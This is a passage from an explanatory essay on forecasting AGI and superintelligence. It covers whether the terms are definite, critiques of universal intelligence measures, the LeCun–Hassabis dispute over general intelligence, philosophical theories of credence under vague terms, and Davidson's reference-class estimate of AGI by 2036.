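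Majumdar concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes can remove AGI status. His proof doesn't establish that, because it requires the size of the change, η, to exceed the failure rate the definition tolerates, δ. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 5 percent of tasks and the system fails 1 percent. If a task the system fails replaces 1 percent of the tasks drawn, the failure rate rises to about 2 percent and the system still qualifies. Disqualifying it this way takes a change of just over 4 percent. In general, a change of size η raises the failure rate by at most η. A system that fails a fraction f of tasks therefore still satisfies the breadth axiom after any change smaller than δ − f, so tiny changes can disqualify only a system that barely qualifies.

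Another of Majumdar's theorems is more useful to forecasters than he suggests. For a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest possible weighted average score is its score on its worst task. Majumdar takes this to rule out a notion of AGI that doesn't depend on the distribution of tasks. But it also implies that a system whose worst score is above the pass mark will pass under any weighting.

A claim about superintelligence can omit the task distribution if the answer is the same for every distribution that anyone would seriously propose. Comparisons of mountains work the same way. Everest is the highest mountain above sea level, but the summit of Chimborazo in Ecuador is farther from the center of the Earth, so "the highest mountain" is ambiguous. "Everest is higher than Ben Nevis" is true on both measures, so a speaker can leave the measure out.

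Majumdar also argues that no program could correctly determine from a system's code, for every system, whether it is an AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which is about programs with no resource limits, so it is doubtful that it applies to systems with fixed limits. Even if it does, it would not make the event indefinite. Every program either eventually stops or doesn't, even though no program can work out which for all programs.

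### Rigging the universal measure

The Legg–Hutter measure was meant to avoid choosing a task distribution by hand, but the weight it gives each environment depends on the choice of reference computer. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that this choice can change the scores almost without limit and concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

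In one proof, Leike and Hutter rig the measure against AIXI, the theoretical agent that is supposed to have the highest score. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press a left-hand button. Imagine an environment that never again rewards an agent that presses left first, and gives full reward forever to an agent that does anything else. A suitable choice of reference computer gives this environment 99 percent of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while an agent that presses right once and then does nothing scores at least 0.99. With a suitable computer, any agent that a program can implement comes close to the maximum score, including one that never does anything.

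They also show that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. If two agents ever behave differently, some computable environment rewards the first and punishes the second. So "better than people in every computable environment" is another definite event with probability zero.

Leike and Hutter agree that the rigged computers in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory test of naturalness that would exclude them. Someone could require that programs translate easily between the chosen computer and a standard one, but would then have to choose the standard. Even in its original form, the measure puts simple learning algorithms in a sensible order, according to *Universal Intelligence* (2007). *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) suggests using a computer that resembles the structure of the real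 world, so that each challenge's weight would reflect how often it really arises. That is sensible but not neutral, because whoever designs the computer has to decide what the real world is like and which parts of it an agent will meet.

Ebtekar and colleagues offer a more principled answer. They measure simplicity from an "information vantage point", which consists of everything the observer can already look up. Spelling out the text of *Hamlet* takes a whole book, but an observer who has a copy needs only the words "text of Hamlet". The vantage point also includes any more suitable computer the observer has access to. They prove that an ideal predictor with this vantage point can do substantially worse than a rival only if the rival's code contains extra information about the data.

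This makes the choice of reference computer much less arbitrary for prediction, but the proof does not cover agents that act. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, so it can correct a bad initial assumption. An agent that starts out wrongly convinced that the right-hand button leads to disaster may never press it, and so never find out that it was wrong. Leike and Hutter build this kind of agent by giving AIXI a bad reference computer.

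Bennett (2023) raises a related worry in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*. A program's behavior depends on the hardware that runs it, so he thinks claims about the intelligence of software alone are not objective. Forecasters can avoid this fairly easily by making predictions about a running system, including its hardware. They can also avoid reference computers by listing tasks and weighting them, but they have to choose the weights themselves because the mathematics doesn't determine them.

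### Are humans general?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks the phrase refers to human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialized. He gave the example of chess, at which he said "we suck" because people don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

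Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that brains are approximately Turing machines, so in theory they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

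Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues developed LeCun's side of the argument in a February 2026 paper. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. They say people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. In reply to Hassabis, they argue that people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

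On that point they have the stronger argument. A cheap laptop could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory, so Hassabis's theoretical property doesn't distinguish intelligent systems from stupid ones. His remark about the 747 is much stronger. An entry on the website GreaterWrong makes a similar case by comparing people with chimpanzees, which are far worse at learning new domains. The entry concedes that nothing is perfectly general. Suppose someone picks a long random string and scrambles it with a function that is extremely hard to reverse. A tiny program with the original string stored in it can "recover" the string instantly, while a superintelligence might never manage it. The entry argues that it would be a fallacy to conclude from this that the range of things people can learn is unremarkable.

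Superintelligence doesn't require people to be general, because the definition uses human abilities only as a standard of comparison. If those abilities cover only a small part of all possible problems, a machine has to beat people only in that part. The chess example supports the other side, because chess is one domain where machines clearly far exceed people.

Goldfeder and colleagues test whether existing definitions of AGI are feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They judge the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because matching a well-educated adult isn't truly general. That objection is to the name, and a badly named event can still be definite, although they reply that a name matters when it describes the goal of a whole field.

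Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that, with limited resources, an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is unlikely to match the best specialized system at either task. That may be true, but a superintelligence has to outperform people, and it could do that even if specialized machines outperformed it. It could also have specialized parts. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves mention models that send each input to a specialized part of the network, and a forecaster has no obvious reason not to count such a model as one system.

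Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks people can't do. They propose to measure it by how fast it learns. "Any" is clearer than "virtually all", but also much stricter, because a single human task that the system could never master would disqualify it. They set no minimum speed, and because a system will learn different tasks at different speeds, an overall score would need to weight the tasks. They also acknowledge that they leave "utility" undefined. Forecasting Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence would require most of the same choices as forecasting superintelligence.

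### Far above every threshold

These arguments rule out some very ambitious readings of "general", such as superiority on all possible problems or under every conceivable weighting of them. They don't rule out the more modest claim that a machine is far better than people at the things people care about. This claim still has many versions, because different people care about different things. But a sufficiently capable system would satisfy all of them, and a forecaster who has that system in mind may not need to choose between them.

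In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving supported this view with a comparison to the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area's edges are vague, but that hardly matters to a driver setting out from Chicago, who has to ask which towns count only when she gets close.

*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses chess as a historical example. There was no exact day on which AI began to play at human level, but it had clearly passed that level by the time programs could easily beat the world champion. The supplement mostly avoids the term AGI for this reason, and treats superintelligence as the more important threshold. Current disagreements show a similar difficulty in dating the arrival of AGI. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four scholars at its San Diego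 campus argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI had already arrived, while others use definitions that current systems don't meet.

Forecasting for a later date reduces ambiguity only if AI is less likely then to meet some definitions of superintelligence but not others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives probability 0.5 to AI failing every serious definition at the end of 2028, 0.1 to it meeting every one, and 0.4 to it meeting some but not others. Her probability of superintelligence could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, depending on the definition. For 2045 she gives 0.15, 0.75 and 0.1, so the range is only 0.75 to 0.85. It is narrower because she thinks AI will probably meet every definition by then.

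An AI system that keeps improving may never satisfy every definition of superintelligence. Chess players have a single rating scale, and a program that keeps improving will eventually pass every mark on it. Cognitive ability has many domains, and a system can improve enormously in most of them without improving in the rest. Suppose a system is far above the best people in 94 of 100 domains and worse than an average adult in the other six. It is superintelligent if the definition requires superiority in "virtually all" domains and that means at least 90 percent, but not on Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity.

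The supplement to If Anyone Builds It distinguishes "superhuman" from "superintelligent" AI. Superhuman AI is clearly better than the smartest people overall but may still lose to them at a few tasks. Neither individuals nor groups of people can compete with superintelligent AI in any practically important domain. The imaginary system might well be superhuman, but whether it is superintelligent depends on whether any of its six weak domains is practically important, and people will disagree about that.

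Making the system ten times better in its 94 strong domains would not settle whether it is generally superintelligent, because by Majumdar's theorem about the worst task, a system below the pass mark on even one task will fail under some choice of weights. The appeal to a distant target therefore fails for systems like this.

According to the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026), Elon Musk said in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, and LeCun replied that there weren't even fully self-driving cars yet. LeCun's example refutes Musk only if driving is one of the domains that count and one exception is enough. Two people could agree about everything AI can and can't do, including driving, and still disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived.

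Defenders of the distant target can reply that such weaknesses won't last, because a system far better than people at AI research could repair them. The GreaterWrong entry gives a reason to expect some of this, since tasks that look different may require much the same mental work, as driving a blue car and driving a red car do. But it also notes that programs became superhuman at Go without being general at all. No definition can settle how far strength in one domain brings strength in others, because that is a fact about AI systems. If the forecaster raised her probability of a lopsided system in 2045 from 0.1 to 0.3, and took the extra 0.2 from her probability of a system that passes every definition, her range for that year would widen to between 0.55 and 0.85.

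## Can a statement have a probability while its terms are unsettled?

A forecaster who expects AI to stay lopsided gets a different probability for each definition of superintelligence. She could choose one definition and forecast that. But people also give probabilities to statements whose terms they have never defined exactly, such as "it will be a cold winter", and others seem to understand them. Philosophers disagree about what such a probability means and whether it has to obey the usual axioms.

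### How a term can be unsettled

Some terms have a blurred boundary. A person with one dollar isn't rich and a person with fifty million is, but we couldn't say whether some people in between are rich even if we knew everything about their finances. The phrase "virtually all" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is blurred in the same way.

Other terms have competing senses. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, imagines a word, "hails", whose meaning is unsettled between "heads" and "tails". Both senses are precise, and nothing favors either. "General intelligence" has some of this problem too, since it can mean skill at paid work or efficiency in learning.

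A term can also be unsettled because nobody has the theory that would reveal its ambiguity. Hartry Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, gives the example of "heavier than". Before Newton, physicists did not distinguish mass from weight. Suppose an astronomer in 1600 had wondered whether a boulder on the Moon was heavier than his church's bell. A boulder with three times the bell's mass would have had only about half its weight, because the Moon's gravity is so weak. Field says that in a case like this the question had no determinate answer, since the astronomer's phrase "sort of stood for" both having more mass and weighing more. The question did have an answer for two objects on Earth, where the one with more mass also weighs more. Field adds that Einstein later exposed a similar ambiguity in "mass" itself, between rest mass and momentum per unit of velocity.

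If a term has a blurred boundary or competing senses, a forecaster can list the acceptable ways of making it exact, which philosophers call sharpenings. The astronomer could not have made that list, because he lacked the concept of mass. Forecasters today may likewise lack a concept they need to make "intelligence" exact. If so, a forecaster who calculates a probability under every definition known in 2026 may still leave out the distinction that turns out to matter.

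### Three cutoffs for 2035

Suppose a forecaster has settled how to count cognitive tasks but not what "virtually all" means. She considers three sharpenings of "general superintelligence by 2035", which require AI to beat top experts at 90, 95 or 99 percent of the tasks by the end of that year. She gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. (All the numbers here are invented.) The sharpenings are nested, since an AI that passes the 99 percent cutoff also passes the other two, so her probabilities for the possible outcomes are as follows.

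| Share of tasks at which AI beats top experts | Probability | Cutoffs that AI passes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 90% | 0.1 | None |
| 90% up to 95% | 0.3 | 90% |
| 95% up to 99% | 0.4 | 90% and 95% |
| 99% or more | 0.2 | All three |

If an editor insists on a single number, she can give each sharpening a weight and take the average. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the result is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.67.

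The formula is the usual way to average over possibilities when we don't know which is true. It is much less clear what the weights measure here, because there may be no true cutoff among the three.

### A hidden boundary

On the epistemic view of vagueness, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, "virtually all" has an exact boundary, perhaps at 96.3 percent, but nobody can find out where it is. The weights can then be the forecaster's probabilities for where the boundary lies. If she thinks its position has nothing to do with how fast AI improves, 0.67 is an ordinary credence, and her credence that there will be no superintelligence by 2035 is 0.33. The great advantage of this view is that it leaves probability theory unchanged.

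There is also a short argument for it, which Field calls Williamson's puzzle. Either Joe is rich or he isn't. If he is, it is a determinate fact that he is, and if he isn't, it is a determinate fact that he isn't. So there is a determinate fact about whether Joe is rich, however much money he has. Field objects that the same argument would establish a fact about whether chocolate or coffee ice cream is better. He accepts that Joe is either rich or not, but he thinks "Joe is rich" can be a weaker claim than "it is a determinate fact that Joe is rich".

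Field considers the epistemic view "beyond belief" because it erases a distinction that scientists need. There are facts about the inside of a black hole that we may never be able to learn. Whether Joe is rich seems to be a different kind of question, because someone who knows every dollar Joe owns and owes isn't missing anything. Williamson replies that people's use of a word fixes its boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. That is hard to accept even for "rich", which millions of people use every day, and harder still for "general superintelligence", a technical phrase whose users have given it conflicting definitions. Nothing they have written seems capable of putting the boundary at 96.3 percent rather than 96.4.

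### Field's leftover belief

Field's own proposal changes the rules for credence. On his account, credence in a statement is the probability that the statement is *determinately* true. In the 2035 example, we can take "determinately true" to mean true under all three sharpenings. (Field doubts that sharpenings can explain what "determinately" means, because we would already need the notion to say which sharpenings are acceptable.) The forecaster's credence in superintelligence is therefore 0.2, the probability that AI passes every cutoff. Her credence that there will be no superintelligence is 0.1, the probability that it passes none. These add up to only 0.3, and the remaining 0.7 is her probability that the question has no determinate answer. She is still certain that there either will or won't be superintelligence by 2035, so Field's account keeps the ordinary laws of logic and gives up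 only the third axiom of probability, which says that the probabilities of incompatible statements add.

Someone with credences of 0.2 for and 0.8 against expects AI to fall short, while someone with 0.2 for and 0.1 against gives the remaining 0.7 to outcomes in which people know what AI can do and still argue about what to call it. Field compares two mathematicians thinking about the size of the set of real numbers, which the standard axioms don't settle. One believes there is a right answer and looks for evidence of it, while the other believes there isn't and regards each possible size as worth exploring. Similarly, a forecaster who gives 0.7 to outcomes where only the label is disputed has a reason to ask which definition she needs instead of looking for more evidence about AI.

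But the account gives odd results once the facts are known. Suppose that at the end of 2035 everyone agrees that AI beats top experts at 97 percent of tasks. The forecaster's credence in superintelligence falls from 0.2 to 0, and her credence in its absence from 0.1 to 0. Williams (2010), in *Degree supervaluational logic*, calls this position "rejectionism", because someone who is sure that a case is indeterminate has to reject both the statement and its negation. An averager's credence in superintelligence would be 0.8, since AI has passed the two cutoffs with weights of 0.5 and 0.3.

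Field's numbers also make poor betting odds. Dietz, in *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth*, applies a standard test of rational credence, which is whether someone who treats their credences as fair prices can be made to lose money for certain. The forecaster would charge 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if there is superintelligence, and 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if there isn't. She believes one of the two tickets must win, so she expects to collect 30 cents, pay out a dollar and lose 70 cents whatever happens.

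A defender of Field can reply that nobody should bet on a question that may have no answer, so the numbers were never meant as prices. Dietz answers that Field must still say what the numbers are. If a credence of 0.2 isn't a willingness to pay 20 cents, it needs another interpretation, and Dietz finds no plausible one in Field's paper. A simpler way to keep the information in Field's numbers is to read them as ordinary probabilities of definite events. The probability that AI passes every cutoff is 0.2, the probability that it passes none is 0.1, and the probability that it passes only some is 0.7. These add up to 1, so betting at these odds doesn't expose anyone to a guaranteed loss.

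### Schiffer's second kind of belief

In *The Things We Mean* (2003), Stephen Schiffer argued that there are two kinds of partial belief. One is ordinary uncertainty, such as wondering whether a hidden penny landed heads. The other, which he calls vagueness-related partial belief, is the ambivalence of someone who can see every hair on Harry's head and is still drawn both to calling him bald and to denying it. He thinks this second kind doesn't follow the axioms of probability. In *Vagueness, partial belief, and logic*, Field (2016) identifies two novel claims in Schiffer's theory, that vagueness is a psychological phenomenon and that it is indeterminate whether classical logic applies where vagueness matters.

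The difference shows up when "and" joins two borderline statements. MacFarlane's *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* gives the example of two coins. If someone tosses both, the probability that coin A lands heads and coin B lands tails is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now suppose that coin A is borderline shiny and coin B is borderline old, and that someone who has examined them half-believes that A is shiny and half-believes that B is old. If shininess and age are independent, the probability axioms again require a credence of 0.25 that A is shiny *and* B is old. Schiffer allows 0.5, because on his rule belief in the joint statement equals the weaker of the two beliefs.

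This matters for superintelligence because a claim of generality combines claims about many domains. Suppose a system's test results are all known, and in each of ten domains it is a borderline case of "greatly exceeding" humans. Multiplying ten credences of 0.5 gives about 0.001 for the claim that it greatly exceeds humans in all ten, while Schiffer's rule gives 0.5. MacFarlane agrees that multiplying seems wrong in such cases. He says it doesn't seem irrational to believe that Harry is bald and thin and nice about as firmly as one believes that he is bald.

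But a forecaster can avoid the tiny number without giving up the axioms. She should multiply her credences only if the ten questions are independent, and they probably aren't, because the same word, "greatly", is unsettled in all ten. If a lenient reading of it would make the system qualify in one domain, it would probably do so in the others too. Her credence in the joint claim could then be close to 0.5. Shininess and age have no such link, so the two coins support Schiffer's view better than superintelligence does.

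Schiffer's rule also goes wrong when two statements are connected. MacFarlane borrows an example about two borderline tall men, Tek and Tim, in which Tek is the taller. Someone believes that Tek is tall to degree 0.5 and that Tim is tall to degree 0.4. On Schiffer's account, they also believe "Tek is not tall" to degree 0.5, so they should believe "Tim is tall and Tek is not" to degree 0.4, exactly as firmly as "Tim and Tek are both tall". That is absurd, because Tek must be tall by any standard that makes Tim tall. The same problem would arise with two AI systems if one were better than the other at everything.

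Forecasts raise a further difficulty because a forecaster is both uncertain what AI will be able to do and ambivalent about what would count. Schiffer holds that a person's ordinary and vagueness-related degrees of belief in a statement and its negation must together add up to 1. But MacFarlane applies the rules from Schiffer's worked examples to a case that mixes the two kinds of belief and gets a total of 0.97. Until someone repairs the rules, Schiffer's account can't supply reliable numbers for the 2035 example, though his distinction between uncertainty and ambivalence is still good.

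### One credence for each sharpening

Williams's *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* works with supervaluationism, the theory that a vague statement is determinately true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its terms precise, determinately false if it is false under every one, and indeterminate otherwise. Each way of making the terms precise gives the forecaster a credence, and her state of mind is the whole set of credences rather than a single number. For superintelligence by 2035, the set is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9.

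People often report such a set as a range, here 0.2 to 0.9, but the range includes numbers, such as 0.75, that none of the three cutoffs gives. Philosophers who use sets of credences because evidence is limited often include the values in between. Williams thinks doing so is arbitrary when the set comes from unsettled language.

On this account, a statement can have an exact probability even if one of its terms is unsettled. Suppose the word "hails" means either heads or tails, but it isn't settled which. The probability that a fair coin will land hails is still 0.5, because it is 0.5 under either meaning. Now imagine a company that tosses a fair coin to decide which of two AI systems to build. Archive is superb at office work but has no lasting memory. Apprentice has the general knowledge and all the other mental abilities of a well-educated adult, but no professional training. Only Archive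 would be an AGI under OpenAI's charter, and only Apprentice would be one under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, who test for those abilities. The probability that the company will build an AGI is therefore 0.5 under either definition.

On Field's account, the credence that the company will build an AGI is 0, and so is the credence that it won't, because the definitions disagree on every outcome. His numbers measure how likely the definitions are to agree, while Williams's set contains the probability on each definition. Field suggests that one could report a range from the credence for a statement to 1 minus the credence against it. In the 2035 example, this range is 0.2 to 0.9, the same as the range of Williams's set, because the cutoffs are nested. For the company's coin toss, Field's range would be 0 to 1.

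In *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, Mahtani locates the vagueness in a different word, "credence". If someone asks how confident you are that your neighbor has a tin of sardines, you might say 0.352, but you could just as easily say 0.353. Mahtani compares this with a resting heart rate, which varies a little between lying down in a cool room and sitting up in a warm one. Your resting heart rate is clearly between 20 and 200 beats a minute, but no exact figure is clearly correct. She concludes that you have one exact credence about the sardines under each way of making "credence" precise, but that no number is clearly the right one.

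So our forecaster's 0.6 for the 95 percent cutoff may be blurred too, even though the cutoff is exact. But Mahtani's approach makes it easy to compare people. The more usual approach gives each person their own set of credences, and then needs an extra rule for when one person is more confident than another. Mahtani instead sharpens the whole language at once, for everybody, and checks whether the comparison holds under each sharpening. The same method works for definitions of superintelligence. Suppose a second forecaster gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 for the three cutoffs. He is less confident than she is under every cutoff, so they disagree about AI itself, even though his range, 0.1 to 0.8, overlaps heavily with hers.

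### What the weights could mean

The forecaster who published 0.67 gave the sharpenings weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If there is no hidden boundary, the weights can't be probabilities of where it lies. They could be shares of the acceptable sharpenings. In *Degree supervaluational logic*, Williams develops a proposal that draws on work by David Lewis, Hans Kamp and Dorothy Edgington. If a statement is true under 80 percent of its sharpenings, it is determinate to degree 0.8, and a person who knows this should have a credence of 0.8. The forecaster doesn't yet know how well AI will do, so she averages over the outcomes. The degree is 0 if AI passes no cutoff, 0.5 if it passes only the 90 percent cutoff, 0.8 if it passes two, and 1 if it passes all three:

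0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.67.

But the shares depend on how we list the sharpenings. If the three cutoffs count equally, the average is 0.57. If someone adds a fourth cutoff at 90.1 percent, with a probability of almost 0.9, the average rises to about 0.65 without any new evidence about AI. There are infinitely many possible cutoffs, and Williams is agnostic about whether there is a privileged way to count them. He also mentions weighting each sharpening by how well it fits the facts that give a term its meaning, such as how people use the term. The weights would then at least measure something, but he expects any particular method to be controversial.

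The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith reaches a similar formula from a different theory, on which statements can be partly true. He holds that a person's credence should equal the degree of truth they expect. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, objects that this leaves no room for personal judgment. Bob and Cam both know exactly how tall Tek is, but Bob uses "tall" more generously, so he is more inclined to call Tek tall. Smith's formula requires them to have the same credence. If we let each person choose their own weights instead, Bob and Cam can differ, but so can two forecasters who expect the same things from AI. One might publish 0.67 and the other 0.4, and readers would think they disagreed about the technology.

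Smith advises against ordinary bets on vague statements because nobody could settle them, and suggests bets that pay in proportion to how true the statement turns out to be. Keefe calls these unworkable, since the parties would have no way to agree on the degree of truth. But they could agree in advance on how much to pay at each cutoff. A contract might pay 50 cents if AI passes the 90 percent cutoff, another 30 cents if it passes 95 percent, and another 20 cents if it passes 99 percent. The forecaster's fair price for this bundle of three definite bets is 67 cents, which is the average payment she expects, not the probability of any particular event.

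The weights could also be predictions about which cutoff people will adopt. The forecaster might think a panel of judges in 2035 has a 50 percent chance of adopting the 90 percent cutoff, a 30 percent chance of adopting 95 percent, and a 20 percent chance of adopting 99 percent. "The judges will announce that superintelligence has arrived" is then a definite event that people can bet on. Its probability is 0.67 if the judges' choice doesn't depend on how well AI has done, but it could be very different if they look at the results first. For example, if they always chose a cutoff that AI had failed when there was one, they would announce superintelligence only if AI passed all three, which has a probability of 0.2. The judges' announcement also may not be what the forecaster wanted to predict.

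In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams uses the weights to set how likely an agent should be to choose each option. His main example, taken from Peter van Inwagen, is about Alpha, who cares only about his own future and is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet. A person called Omega will come out, and it will be indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha an investment in which he pays about 100 dollars now and Omega receives thousands. If the Cabinet gave Alpha a 50 percent chance of survival, he could average over the two possibilities, and on Williams's numbers he should invest. Williams proposes that when survival is indeterminate, Alpha should instead choose at random, with a probability of investing equal to the share of sharpenings on which investing is the better choice.

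Suppose someone offers our forecaster a ticket for 70 cents that pays a dollar if there is general superintelligence by 2035. The ticket is worth 90 cents to her under the 90 percent cutoff, 60 cents under the 95 percent cutoff and 20 cents under the 99 percent cutoff. It is worth more than its price only under the 90 percent cutoff, so on Williams's rule, with the weights as shares, her chance of buying is 0.5. At a price of 50 cents, the ticket is also worth buying under the 95 percent cutoff, and her chance of buying rises to 0.8. An averager would always refuse the ticket at 70 cents and always buy it at 50.

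Random choices can lose the forecaster money. She might buy the ticket for 80 cents, relying on the 90 percent cutoff, and sell it an hour later for 30 cents, relying on the 99 percent cutoff. She would have lost 50 cents for certain. To prevent this, Williams requires earlier choices to constrain later ones. Once the forecaster has bought at 80 cents, she can rely only on the 90 percent cutoff, and she shouldn't sell for less than 90 cents.

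The philosopher Adam Elga found a harder problem. Suppose someone offers the forecaster one cent to wait five minutes before deciding whether to buy the ticket for 70 cents, and she knows that she will then choose at random. Under the 90 percent cutoff, buying now gains her 20 cents on average, while waiting gains her only 11 cents, including the one-cent payment, because half the time she will refuse the ticket. Under the other two cutoffs, she does better by refusing now. So waiting is a mistake under every sharpening. Williams agrees that a theory of decision can't forbid her to take the cent, and he explores several repairs.

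Mahtani discusses less erratic rules. Under a rule called Caprice, the forecaster may either buy the ticket for 50 cents or refuse, since each choice is best under some sharpening. Under Maximin, she picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. She therefore refuses to buy, because under the 99 percent cutoff the ticket is worth only 20 cents. She would also refuse to sell such a ticket for 50 cents, because under the 90 percent cutoff it is worth 90 cents. A supervaluationist could also keep the ordinary rule of choosing whatever has the highest expected value, but then it would be indeterminate whether buying the ticket is rational. Mahtani sees this as a problem, because at least one choice should always be clearly rational.

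The forecaster can use any of these rules to decide whether to buy the ticket, but none of them determines whether the seller owes her money if AI ends up at 97 percent. She and the seller have to agree on a cutoff, or on a contract like the one with three payments, before she buys the ticket.

Outside betting, a person's purpose often determines which sharpening matters. Keefe uses Edgington's example of someone who wants coffee and has no desire at all for a drink halfway between coffee and tea. Calling the drink "half coffee" doesn't make it half as good as coffee to that person. Similarly, a hospital deciding whether to train more radiologists needs the probability that AI will read scans better than they do. If AI does, the decision will be the same whether or not anyone calls the system superintelligent.

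## With the definition fixed, is there one correct probability?

Suppose forecasters agree on which cognitive tasks to count and how to weight them, and that general superintelligence by 2035 means AI that beats top experts at 95 percent of those tasks by the end of that year. Two well-informed people who understand this definition in the same way might still give the event probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6. If they gave those probabilities for rolling an even number on a die, we could show that both were wrong by rolling it a few hundred times, but we can't repeat the next nine years to test their forecasts of superintelligence.

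### Choosing the past cases

An insurer estimates a customer's risk from the records of similar people, but it has to choose which similarities to use. A woman of 58 who smokes and swims every morning belongs to the class of women her age, the class of smokers and the class of daily swimmers. The death rates in those classes differ, so the estimate depends on which class the insurer chooses. This is called the reference class problem. The insurer can reduce it by looking only at women of 58 who smoke and swim daily, if the records include enough of them.

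People usually treat the reference class problem as a difficulty for the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects most other views as well. It affects theories that treat probability as credence, even though people can have a credence without consulting any class. If such a theory allows any credences that obey the axioms, it doesn't explain why probability should guide decisions. If it requires people to fit their credences to the evidence, they again have to decide which past cases are evidence about this one. Hájek answers that probability is fundamentally conditional. The woman has one probability of dying given that she smokes and another given that she swims, and we needn't ask which is the real one. He concedes that this doesn't settle which of them to act on.

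Forecasters of superintelligence can't narrow the class as the insurer does, because a class of things very like it would be empty.

### Davidson's 1 in 300

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk, Tom Davidson examined how far reference classes could be used to forecast AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and has since learned only how much time, labor and computing power researchers have used, and that they haven't built AGI. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

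One old answer is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts as though one success and one failure had already occurred. After 64 years without AGI, from 1957 to 2020, that makes one success in 66 trials, so the probability for 2021 is 1/66. The probability over the 16 years to 2036 is about 20 percent. Davidson rejected this rule because it also gives AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten years. The trivial change of counting each month as a trial, instead of each year, also raises the ten-year figure to 99 percent.

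He therefore replaced the 50 percent with a much lower first-trial probability, which he chose by looking at four reference classes. The last column below shows the result of his formula for each figure.

| Reference class | Probability of success in the first year | Probability of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build (cautious reading) | 1/300 | 4.2% |
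| The same class (optimistic reading) | 1/50 | 12% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
| Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 8.9% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson considered all of these arguments fairly weak. The mathematical conjectures had the best data, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He found the first class most relevant, and had a list of 11 successes for it with a median completion time of 75 years. He acknowledged that such a list favors fields that succeeded. His central choice was 1/300.

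That figure works as though the field had already seen 300 attempts and one success. After 64 more failures there has been one success in 364, so the probability of failure in 2021 is 363/364. If 2021 fails, the probability of failure in 2022 is 364/365, and so on up to 378/379 for 2036. When we multiply the 16 fractions, each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 363/379. The probability of AGI by 2036 is

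1 − 363/379 = 16/379 ≈ 4.2%.

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on what counts as a trial. A trial could be a 1 percent increase in the total years of work done by AI researchers. Davidson estimated that this total was growing by about 11 percent a year, against 4.3 percent for American research in general. Trials in AI were therefore accumulating unusually quickly, and his central figure rose to 8 percent. Or a trial could be a 1 percent increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. Chips were getting cheaper and companies were spending more, so there would be many more trials before 2036, and the figure rose to 15 percent. If he also raised the first-trial probability and started counting in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, he got 28 percent. The later start leaves out 44 years of failure. His overall estimate,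 an average that he weighted by intuition, was 8 percent, within a range from 1 to 18 percent.

Even the count of failures depends on a definition. Hardly anyone would dispute that the years up to 2020 were failures by Davidson's definition of AGI. To update the yearly calculation to the end of 2026, a forecaster has to decide whether the next six years were failures too. If they were, ten years remain and the probability by 2036 drops to 10/379, or 2.6 percent. The probability is 1 under the older definitions of AGI that Musser says AI met several years ago. Davidson also admitted that his judgments about reference classes would probably not change if he made the definition slightly easier or harder. A forecaster could therefore choose 1/300 for both AGI and superintelligence, although superintelligence is clearly harder to achieve.

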